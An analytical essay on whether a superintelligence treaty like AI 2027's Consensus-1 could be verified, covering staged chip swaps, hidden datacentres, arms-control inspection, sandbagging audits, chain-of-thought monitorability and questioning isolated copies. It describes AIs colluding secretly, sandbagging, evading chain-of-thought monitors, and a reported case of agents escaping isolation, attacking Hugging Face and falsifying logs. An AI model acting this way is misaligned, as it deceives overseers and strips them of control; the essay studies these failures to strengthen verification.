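DeepCent-2 can't tell from watching the swap whether Consensus-1 is loyal or secretly works for Agent-5. In both cases, the chips arrive on schedule and the monitors confirm that America has installed its share. A disloyal Consensus-1 has every reason to behave well until the last old chip is gone. An offer from Agent-5 to go first wouldn't prove Consensus-1 loyal either, because Agent-5 loses nothing by going first if the successor secretly works for it.

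If DeepCent-2 is going to back out, it should therefore do so before the swap begins. The gradual process protects DeepCent-2 more each week if the successor is honest, but if the successor is dishonest, DeepCent-2 gets weaker each week and may have no way to respond by the time it notices something wrong.

A design mistake might also leave Consensus-1 serving neither parent. Both parents could then fight it together, and they would have more chips than it did until half of the combined total had changed over. Staging therefore has an advantage over a sudden swap, because the parents could catch some errors while they could still reverse course. But it only helps with errors that show up early, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably try to hide them.

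Replacing the old AIs in stages means Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 don't have to worry about each other reneging, but only if they have already verified Consensus-1's design. They still have to trust Consensus-1 to enforce their promises, and DeepCent-2 has to trust it more than Agent-5 does.

### Chips are not armies

Counting chips also leaves out where they are. The defector's new chips sit in its own buildings and use its own electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, describes shutdown as the last resort against a datacentre that breaks the rules, and an easy one because an operator can cut power to the whole facility from a single point. A defector could also cut power to chips that obey the treaty. Those chips would then drop out of the fight, leaving k(1 − f) against 1.

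Nor does a new chip have to be worth exactly as much as an old one. Superintelligences would presumably design faster chips, but the locks and seals that the treaty requires could slow them down. The table shows how much of the swap the two sides would have to complete before the stronger one lost its advantage:

| Assumption | Stronger side has 2 times as many chips | Stronger side has 5 times as many chips |
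|---|---|---|
| Old and new chips count equally | 25% | 40% |
| New chips are twice as effective | 14% | 25% |
| New chips are half as effective | 40% | 57% |
| Defector can switch off its own new chips | 50% | 80% |

The slowdown ending says the AIs need not track down every chip. Once a "supermajority" of chips on both sides runs the new AI, attacking the other country would first require winning a "tough civil war". If a supermajority means two thirds, that is enough in every case in the table except the last, where a side with a fivefold advantage could cut the power to its own chips running the new AI. To prevent this, Consensus-1 would need early control of the power stations and whoever guards the datacentres.

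Weapons complicate staged replacement even more, because many don't need a datacentre. AI 2027 lists autonomous kamikaze drones that work without a signal. A few spies could smuggle in large numbers of these drones and launch them at datacentres from a few kilometres away. In the slowdown ending, robots that lose their internet connection fall back on smaller AIs in their own bodies, which are good enough for most simple jobs. A country could therefore replace 80% of its datacentre chips and still have an army that runs the old software. In a short war, the side that destroyed the other's datacentres first might win even with far fewer chips.

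Nuclear weapons fit the model worst. In the AI Futures Project's early-2026 scenario, neither misaligned AI manages to compromise any country's nuclear command systems, so humans keep control of the weapons. If that also holds in the race ending, human commanders could decide the outcome of a civil war between old and new AIs, and they would know less than either side about what was happening.

A footnote to the slowdown ending suggests a partial fix: replace the most important chips first, so that a side would lose a lot by defecting even early on. If the first tenth of a country's chips provided two fifths of its strength, a fivefold advantage would disappear after a tenth of the swap. The chips that control weapons and electricity seem like the obvious place to start, but they are also the ones each side would least like to give up before seeing the other do the same.

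### Who hunts for the hidden datacentres?

In an appendix on verification, AI 2027 says that each side would assume the other had a few secret clusters despite the treaty. It estimates that a cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast. It expects such clusters to lose to the big monitored datacentres, even if the datacentres run less capable AIs at first.

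For Agent-5, though, 5% is a lot. In 2028, it does a century of thinking in six months. If thinking time scales with chips, 5% of that compute would still give it five years of thinking in the same period. That probably wouldn't be enough to defeat Consensus-1, but it might be enough to plan sabotage or design a biological weapon.

The 5% figure is close to the share of chips that researchers can't account for today. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder too, leaving around a million chips, or about 5% of the total. It is also harder to find out where a chip is than who owns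 it. Epoch had identified facilities that house only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

How easy a datacentre is to find depends mainly on its cooling equipment. The study measures size in units of Nvidia's H100 chip:

- At 10,000 H100s, a datacentre draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd next to such a small building. Satellites can usually find it.
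- At 1,000 H100s, it can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel.
- At 100 H100s, it fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

One satellite-image classifier detected every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Nobody was trying to hide those buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that someone could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. One of the proposed treaties they compare would monitor clusters of just 16 H100s.

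Treaty-bound machines inside the country would have a much better chance of finding hidden datacentres than foreign satellites would. Closer inspection from the air requires access to the country's airspace, and checking electricity use requires help from its power companies. A Consensus-1 that already ran most of the Chinese economy would have both, along with delivery records and factory logs. This is the most convincing part of the box's argument about hidden datacentres. It also fills a gap in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, which doesn't cover how America and China would check each other's enforcement or what happens after someone finds a violation.

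But the search for hidden clusters is fair only if Consensus-1 is. If DeepCent-2 doubts the design, it has reason to keep a hidden cluster as insurance, and an honest Consensus-1 would be right to expose it. A Consensus-1 that secretly served Agent-5 would also expose that cluster but leave Agent-5's alone, removing DeepCent-2's last possible protection against the fraud.

The hunt also can't find every copy, because an AI that isn't running needs no cooling and almost no electricity, only a disk to hold its weights. In the early-2026 scenario, Agent-4 copies its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world before China shuts it down. A stored copy is harmless until someone provides chips to run it, so the long-term defence is to control where new chips go.

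In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart also recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of hoping to detect secret datacentres, partly because many small datacentres can increasingly train a model together. Chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors watch those factories, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins.

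This advantage might not last until 2029 in the race ending. By then superintelligences have spent a year building factories in zones that few humans understand, and a secret chip plant, which Koopmanschap and Barten judge infeasible today, may be easier to build.

### A ceremony, several months, or a year

The length of the swap matters because it determines how long the stronger side's window stays open. The three stories with a Consensus-1 give very different answers:

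| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Early-2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2029 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| Time to replace the chips | Unstated, less than a year | Several months | Nearly a year |
| Progress along the way | A ceremony | "A significant minority" by October 2028 | First new chips in spring 2028, a majority by the end of the year |
| Old chips in the meantime | Not described | Keep running until replaced | About 90% of AI compute shut down at first |

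The slowdown ending doesn't specify what share counts as a significant minority. If it is a third and America still has its fivefold advantage, America would have about 3.3 against 2.7 in October, three months after the agreement. It could still break the treaty and expect to win, at least in the simple model. The treaty would hold because America wanted it to, so it would still depend on a kind of trust.

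The AI Futures Project's early-2026 scenario treats the interim period as a more serious problem. The governments switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. Inspectors from several countries stay on site. Later, the datacentres get tamper-resistant "server verifiers", which let auditors confirm that a server isn't training an AI, and the cables are restored. These measures are expensive. AI companies ration access and withdraw their costliest models, and some people fear an economic collapse.

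Replacing the AIs in stages also makes hidden chips more dangerous for a while. Intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared compute below 5% of the total, but when only 10% is running legally, a hidden 5% is half as large as the legal supply. The hidden chips would also have their cables intact, so a secret datacentre might be the best place in the world to train an AI during those first months. AI 2027 acknowledges that the treaty could break down at any time.

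Chip production explains much of the difference between the stories. In the early-2026 scenario, the world has few robot factories when the AIs make their deal. In the race ending, the zones mass-produce robots by 2029, so they could probably produce new chips faster. They would also have more old chips to replace, because the two countries have been building up for longer.

Without superintelligences, the job would take much longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure their own computation, and four more years to get enough of them into use. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War. If the same factor applied to the four-year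 rollout, it would take around ten months. That is close to the early-2026 estimate, but it leaves out the development time. A single ceremony therefore looks optimistic unless the preparations began long before.

### What exists in 2026

To confirm a swap, each side has to know that the other side's old chips are gone or switched off and that its new chips can run only Consensus-1. Checking the old chips needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting datacentres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Confirming that a chip is off is also simple. They argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, and the early-2026 scenario relies on that substitution in its first months. Such access requires governments to let foreign inspectors into their most secret buildings.

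Checking what a running chip does is harder. Software can already recognise AI training from measurements such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in that study weren't trying to fool anyone. An operator can disguise one kind of work as another, and researchers haven't systematically tested such software against deliberate evasion.

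Some laboratory work now takes cheating into account. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tries to identify what a single Nvidia H200 is running from physical signals such as its power draw. Its 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings last five seconds each and cover 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a closely related problem on the same type of chip, including cases where an operator hides training inside a declared job of answering users. Both are early tests on individual chips, while a national stock would number in the millions.

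Most of this research aims to distinguish training from ordinary use, as a treaty that bans training requires. For the swap, inspectors would need to know *which* AI a chip is running, because Agent-5 and Consensus-1 could both be in ordinary use. The early-2026 scenario includes a reliable way to recognise Agent-4 by its "fingerprint", but the AI Futures Project calls this highly uncertain.

Other prototypes deal with identifying chips and keeping records. Today's methods for confirming a chip's location rely on a secret key stored inside it, which someone with physical access might extract and use to fake the location. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, instead identify each chip by small differences in its hardware. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Such a fingerprint could help show that the chips America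 destroys in public are the ones it declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. It explicitly does not cover undeclared chips.

The locked chips at the centre of the slowdown ending are still a proposal. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which AI 2027 mentions as the basis for its AIs' plan. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which monitors the chip's activity and signs statements about it. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys. It could also permanently disable the chip by burning out many microscopic fuses. Aarne and Petrie (2025) still call this a "proposed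 technology" in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, though Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and retrofit it to existing chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which has to authorise the chip's work. The paper suggests that future versions could require permission from several independent parties. If the two countries were those parties, neither could switch a chip from Consensus-1 back to its old AI without the other's consent. But the paper warns that new chips take years to design and make, and even longer to displace old ones.

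Software alone probably can't verify what a computer has run yet. Cryptography could in principle prove this without revealing any secrets, but according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, it is still "egregiously expensive" for AI. Ansari concludes more generally that the mechanisms most useful for treaties are the least mature.

He also argues that governments should aim for chips that reliably show signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip will be tamper-proof against a determined state. The slowdown ending's chips are "tamper-evident" too. That standard fits a staged swap quite well, since the other side could see a broken seal on one batch and stop before it replaced the next. But the seals would have to work against a superintelligence, and none of these prototypes has been tested against one. They would also need to be ready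 in time. In a footnote to the early-2026 scenario, the AI Futures Project says its treaty's verification measures work only because people invested in them beforehand.

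## What international inspectors could verify

The monitors at the chip-replacement ceremony in *AI 2027* could count the old chips, seal the new ones and, with better versions of today's prototypes, confirm that every new chip runs the declared file. This replacement verification would establish that the swap happened. Even with perfect chip-tracking tools, though, human inspectors couldn't determine what goals Consensus-1 has or how it will act. The story seems to leave that task, design verification, to the two AIs.

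The public treaty needs both:

| Claim behind the public treaty | How monitors could check it | True in the race ending? |
|---|---|---|
| America and China have replaced their old chips | Count the chips and watch the swap | Yes |
| Both countries run the same successor | Compare the files | Presumably |
| The American and Chinese AIs designed it together | Read both sides' design records | Yes |
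| It wants America, China and everyone else to flourish | No known method | No |

Monitors could truthfully certify everything in this table except Consensus-1's goals. An ordinary treaty violation, such as hiding a missile, gives inspectors something to find. In the race ending, both countries can follow every provision, and only the description of Consensus-1 is false.

Other evidence would mislead the monitors in the same way. AI 2027 suggests in an appendix that advanced lie detectors could support an agreement, because each country could ask the other's officials whether they were violating it. In the race ending, the officials would say no and pass, since the AIs have deceived them too. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. The safety case is true,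 according to a footnote, but it doesn't cover what Agent-5 might do on its own initiative.

Inspectors would also learn little about whether Consensus-1 is hostile by watching it after the swap. In the story, public confidence grows with every week that passes without treachery, but a quiet period should reassure only someone who expects a hostile AI to attack early. Suppose a monitor starts out thinking Consensus-1 is 50% likely to be hostile, and that a hostile Consensus-1 would be 95% likely to behave well for a year while it gained power. After a quiet year, the monitor should still put the chance of hostility at almost 49% (0.475 divided by 0.975).

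### What the INF Treaty could count

"Trust, but verify", the slogan for Consensus-1, is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous in his dealings with the Soviet Union. He repeated it in December 1987, when he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles, and the other side's inspectors visited the sites, checked the numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed. The two countries eliminated almost 2,700 missiles.

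INF Treaty inspectors didn't need to know what either government intended, because a crushed or burned missile can't be fired. The public destruction of Agent-5's chips would work in much the same way. But Consensus-1 would then replace Agent-5 and run both countries, whereas the INF Treaty didn't require either country to accept a replacement for its missiles.

The treaty also left out the nuclear warheads, so each side could remove and keep a missile's nuclear device before destroying the rest. Warheads are harder to inspect because their designs are secret, and an inspector who learned too much could help other countries build them. Researchers who work on dismantling them therefore have to establish what an object is without looking inside. The inspectors of Consensus-1 would have a similar problem for a different reason, since they could look at every line of it and still not understand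 it.

### A red light and a green light

The host country needs to know that a device for measuring warheads won't leak the country's secrets, and the inspectors need to know that its readings are true. Under the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, both parties therefore have to confirm that the equipment matches an agreed specification, can't acquire sensitive information and can perform only agreed tasks.

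Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, started building a device together in 2007 to check whether a sealed container holds the declared material. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes how it works. A detector records the gamma radiation from the container, and an electronic unit compares it with the radiation expected from the declared material. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means it is missing or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes its data. Because nobody sees anything except the light, the two countries considered joint design essential for both sides to believe the result.

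One prototype was built in each country, using standard commercial parts that are easy to examine. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to swap out any module, which they can then check thoroughly for unauthorised changes.

In June 2009 Britain and Norway tested the prototypes in Norway, in an exercise with their roles reversed. The Norwegians played Torland, a nuclear power with ten "Odin" bombs left, and the British played inspectors from Luvania who were there to watch Torland dismantle one. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Over several days the inspectors swept rooms for radiation and sealed the containers and doors. They marked each seal with glitter set in glue, which forms a random pattern they could photograph and compare later.

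During the exercise, some seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times inspectors outnumbered the host staff available to escort them. But the device showed a green light all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process.

The inspectors still couldn't confirm that the object had originally been an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem". Inspectors can follow an item from one sealed container to the next, but they "can only confirm what has been declared". Documents about the bomb's history helped a little, though they weren't proof.

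Inspectors could confirm that both countries run the reference copy of Consensus-1, but Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 supply both that copy and the description of its goals. Even a perfect chain of custody would show only that everyone received the AI those two systems designed.

The warhead inspectors could at least rely on known physics, whereas nobody knows of a similar signature that would show an AI wants humanity to flourish. Plutonium gives off a characteristic pattern of gamma rays, and by 2015 the British-Norwegian device could also check in the laboratory whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

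### When both sides' experts want the same fraud

Joint design is useful in arms control because the two sides' experts have opposed interests. The British and Norwegian engineers were friendly, but in a real inspection the host would look for ways the device could leak the host's secrets, and the inspector would look for ways the host could fake a passing result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes an account of a host team and a monitoring team that clashed over who should authenticate the equipment. The monitors didn't expect to have to justify their decisions, but the hosts expected an equal say, partly because a mishandled check could make an honest country look like a cheat. The monitors found the hosts' requests controlling, and when they rebuffed them, the hosts became less confident that the monitors were sincere. The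 friction is unpleasant but useful, since each team is watching for mistakes that would hurt its own side.

Kokotajlo and colleagues apply the same idea to AI chips. In the appendix on verification, the AIs seem confident in a scheme where each country helps design the monitoring hardware and supervises its installation. That could work well for hardware if each country had its own experts.

Suppose a hidden flaw in Consensus-1 would harm both countries, and each country has a loyal team of experts with an 80% chance of finding it. If the teams work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. By 2029, however, the experts on both sides are AIs that want Consensus-1 to serve them instead of humans. If these AIs put the flaw there deliberately, the chance that neither side reports it is about 100%, and adding more copies of the same two AIs doesn't reduce it.

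The joint design would still look convincing, because much of the checking would be real. DeepCent-2 has strong reason to search Agent-5's work for tricks, and human observers might see the two AIs argue for weeks over a single component. Those arguments would be good evidence that neither AI had cheated the other, but an observer could easily mistake them for evidence that the humans hadn't been cheated either.

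An outside observer could help if it had its own expertise. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, filled this role in the British-Norwegian project. But a monitor from a third country in 2029 would probably have no comparably capable AI to consult. In the slowdown ending, some European leaders call for an independent AI effort in early 2028, but Europe's capabilities remain insufficient. Nothing in the race ending suggests that any third country does better.

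Norway and the United Kingdom also distinguish between trust and confidence. Countries can distrust each other's intentions and still be confident that they would catch any cheating, or trust each other and have little ability to detect a change in behaviour. Hosts and inspectors became friendlier as their exercises went on, and Norway and the United Kingdom warn that a party may mistake the trust it has built for confidence in the process. Much the same happens in the race ending, where even suspicious people often come to like Agent-5 after long conversations with it, without getting any better at telling what it wants.

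### How well people can audit an AI

Auditors can measure how often they miss secrets hidden in today's models. One team plants a secret in some models, and another team tries to find it without knowing which models have one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run at the UK AI Security Institute with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability.

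A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, which is called sandbagging. The other three did not, but had quirks that could make them look suspicious. A blue team of about the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging, and could compare them with a weaker model it knew to be harmless. To win outright, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each model that was doing it and at most 50% to each of the others, and give evidence that a referee could follow.

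In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception inside the networks. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but it still judged only two models correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

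Of the blue team's methods, looking only at what the models wrote worked worst. Probes inside the network correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms on models that weren't sandbagging, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust them. OpenBrain's safety team has much the same trouble with its probes of Agent-4.

Retraining worked best. After retraining on a single correct answer from the test, the sandbagging models always showed their full ability. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore found sandbagging easier to remove than to detect.

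The test was small, with one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, so Taylor and colleagues don't offer a general success rate. It also tested for hidden ability rather than hidden goals. I expect hidden goals to be harder to detect, because there are no known correct answers to check them against, as there are on a maths test.

Auditors also can't assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models showed some awareness of being evaluated and acted differently because of it. If a model does this, a good result shows only that it behaves well when it thinks it is being tested. Building a test that a model mistakes for real use gets harder as models become more capable.

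### Reading what an AI writes to itself

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is the closest auditors can currently get to observing how an AI reaches a decision. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that described this as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

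Chain-of-thought monitoring became less reliable in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

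OpenAI tested how well monitors could catch Astra by reading its chain of thought, both with and without giving the model a reason to evade them, according to the system card passages in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. When it had a reason, Astra could sandbag without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in innocent-looking text, which may limit the evasion to tasks that need little reasoning. But OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* is more pessimistic and predicts that such monitoring will very probably stop serving its current purpose within a year.

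OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This could mean that Astra misbehaves about half as often, or that the monitors are about half as likely to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but an outside inspector would want to know how much those tests depend on the same monitors.

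Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

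### What would still apply to Consensus-1

The bad results probably apply to Consensus-1 more than the good ones do. If a few people can plant behaviour in a fairly ordinary model that another few people can't reliably find, two superintelligences should be able to hide behaviour from human inspectors. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the secret behaviour directly into the models, as a malicious developer might, and that sandbagging which arises by accident could be easier to detect. This makes the test somewhat unrealistic for most AI companies but more realistic for Consensus-1, because its developers really are malicious.

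Retraining is the most encouraging result, but it requires a correct answer to show the model. Inspectors could perhaps use it to find out whether Consensus-1 is hiding an ability to design biological weapons, but not whether it would ever want to release one. Even when testing for a hidden ability, a superintelligence might resist retraining in ways that these models couldn't.

Reading the chain of thought would help inspectors only if Consensus-1 thought in a language humans can follow, and the AIs designing it have no reason to build it that way. Governments could demand it, but that would make Consensus-1 slower or less capable, which the AIs could cite as a reason to refuse.

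False alarms would matter more than they do in a laboratory, because governments would have no reason to believe a correct accusation from an inspector who accuses every design, as the blue team nearly did. In the race ending, critics of Agent-5 complain that AIs wrote its safety cases and that the assumptions look subtly flawed. Their opponents reply that nothing bad has happened and that the critics are grasping at straws. Both sides would say the same things if Agent-5 were honest.

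The slowdown ending has a more hopeful method. OpenBrain first builds Safer-1, which is misaligned but reasons in readable English, and uses it to develop Safer-2, which is both aligned and readable. Humans can't read the thoughts of the more capable Safer-3, but Safer-2 can, and each AI then oversees the next. But by the time of Safer-4, the AIs have written most of the safety case and the tests, and the researchers can't be sure they haven't missed something. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. The race ending has no intact chain of oversight to inspect, because the chain breaks at Agent-4 at the latest.

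### What the treaty would have to require

Inspectors could test Consensus-1's design against a treaty only if the treaty promised something more precise than "flourishing". It would have to say what Consensus-1 will and won't do, for example that it will obey a shutdown order from either government. Such a promise would still be hard to verify, but both sides would know what counted as a failure.

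The inspectors should work in separate teams that share neither tools nor AI advisers. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of missing a planted loyalty. Three independent teams would all miss it about 22% of the time, but three teams relying on the same faulty tool would still miss it 60% of the time. Adding teams also raises the chance of a false accusation. If each team wrongly rejects an honest design 30% of the time, at least one of three independent teams will reject it about 66% of the time. The treaty would need a rule for what happens when the teams disagree.

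Each team should also be tested on models with planted problems and models without them before anyone relies on its verdict. Five planted problems would be too few, because a team that caught all five could still miss up to 45% of such problems, at the 95% confidence level. Catching thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%. Even that limit would apply only to models like the ones in the trial, and Consensus-1 would be far more capable.

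Neither the two parties nor their AIs should build the inspection tools. OpenBrain makes this mistake when it lets Agent-5 design much of the system that monitors Agent-5. Inspectors would do better with models and software from before Agent-4, stored where later AIs couldn't alter them. These tools would be weak and might find nothing in a design they can't analyze, so the treaty should count an inconclusive inspection as a failed one.

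Inspectors would also need access and time. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats say they could prove DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China let them examine its weights, but China refuses because it suspects a trick. Access should be easier to negotiate for a successor that America and China own jointly, although they might not want to give a copy to inspectors from elsewhere. The race ending allows less than a year for the agreement and the entire swap. By comparison, Britain and Norway took about three years to develop and test a box that recognises one radioactive material, and after eight years they still called it a research tool.

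Finally, the inspectors would need the right to refuse deployment, with refusal as the default until they were satisfied. The Oversight Committee did the opposite in 2027, when it kept Agent-4 running because the evidence against it was inconclusive. But refusing Consensus-1 in 2029 would leave Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 in charge, and they are just as misaligned. A veto would protect people only if the old AIs were also switched off. According to the appendix on verification, halting all AI chips would be the easiest agreement to verify, but extremely costly. People would still have to be able to enforce the halt, and in the race ending they have probably lost that ability by the end of 2027.

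## Whether the negotiators could have discovered the private agreement

Even if nobody could find the flaw in Consensus-1, the negotiators might have learned enough about its designers to reject it. They could have discovered that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are misaligned, that the two AIs have an understanding, or that Consensus-1 serves it. Good evidence of any of these would have been a reason not to sign, but they didn't become discoverable at the same time:

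| Date | What there was to discover | What people had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | AIs might turn against their makers | Worries, but little evidence |
| September–October 2027 | Agent-4 is misaligned | The safety team's tests and memo |
| November 2027 | Both countries' AIs may be misaligned | The memo and a Chinese case |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 is gathering power | Slanted advice |
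| 2028 | The two AIs have an understanding | Two very similar war scares |
| 2029 | Consensus-1 serves that understanding | A plan that both AIs recommend |

The AIs make their private agreement in 2028, but *AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably the last month of plausible human control. On that timetable, nobody could have discovered the agreement early enough to matter, though people could have discovered the misalignment in time and came close to doing so.

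### The chances in order

In August 2027 the President already wonders whether the AIs are flattering him and will betray him later, as people often have. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient. A small group of officials plans for a rogue AI anyway, although they think one is unlikely. They worry most that it might escape and seek protection from a foreign adversary. Nobody knows how to prevent this, so they settle for an emergency system that can shut down any datacentre where something looks suspicious.

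That plan would help against an AI that breaks out. Agent-5 stays where it is and gains power with permission, so there is no obvious moment to carry it out. The government also wiretaps OpenBrain's employees that summer and catches China's last spy in the company, but it puts much less effort into finding out whom the AIs might be talking to.

Diplomats come closer to the real problem when they ask whether the two countries could halt research if someone found evidence of AIs going rogue. But Washington prefers to extend its lead, and Chinese overtures about arms control fail. When the evidence arrives a month later, the two governments have no agreed way to share it.

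The misalignment memo is the best chance of discovery in the story. After it leaks in October, Congress subpoenas officials and executives. European leaders accuse America of creating a rogue AI and call for a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. Opponents of a pause inside OpenBrain reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a last-minute treaty with China is an extreme and unlikely option. The Oversight Committee then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, two of those votes change and the result is 6–4 against.

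In November the Chinese leadership also has a case that its own AI is misaligned. Safety researchers in both countries are warning about much the same danger, but nothing in the story suggests that they compare evidence. Comparing it would have been useful because DeepCent built on the stolen Agent-2. Warning signs that appeared in both countries' models would have been harder to dismiss as quirks of one company's tests.

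American officials could reasonably discount China's offer of a pause, because a country three months behind would want one whether or not it believed the AIs were misaligned. They had less excuse for not asking to see the research behind the offer.

By December the remaining evidence is subtler. Critics notice that Agent-5 seems to play down arguments for anything against its interests. Officials could have tested this by asking Agent-5 and a group of human advisers the same questions about restricting Agent-5, then comparing the answers. People could probably still have shut it down.

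The most suspicious fact, that two rival AIs have proposed the same unprecedented plan, is public when the treaty talks begin in 2029. The governments debate the plan with the help of those same AIs. Honest AIs might also have recommended a common successor, so the matching proposals prove little, but they should have prompted someone to ask how the two AIs had arrived at them.

### Questioning copies separately

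OpenBrain had a basic version of this method in April 2027. Researchers could erase or suspend the memory of any copy of Agent-3, so they could ask a copy to assess the same plan twice, described first as OpenBrain's work and then as a competitor's. If the answers differed, they knew something was wrong.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first locks Agent-4's shared memory, so its half a million copies have to message one another in English on Slack and invent new lies to protect their old ones. Researchers question frozen versions of Agent-4 separately and catch them in contradictions.

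To see why this can work so well, suppose two isolated copies have to make up answers to ten questions, each with five equally plausible answers. They will match on all ten about once in ten million attempts. If they agreed on a story beforehand, they will match every time.

The same method could in principle have exposed the private agreement. Interrogators could have asked each copy of Agent-5 when it last contacted DeepCent-2, how it sent the message and what it offered. But a copy that had never heard of the agreement would honestly deny it. Agent-5's 400,000 copies share a memory bank, but Agent-5 could remove the relevant memories before handing any copies over.

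The negotiators would therefore have needed dated copies, frozen without warning and stored on machines whose security no suspect AI handled. In the race ending, Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and Agent-5 designs much of the monitoring. Anyone who asked for an isolated copy in 2029 would have relied on Agent-5 to isolate it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Isolation has already failed in the real world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They also falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI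 incident channel*.

The attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Large numbers of AIs can therefore coordinate for days without their developer understanding what is happening, which makes secret contact between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 easier to believe.

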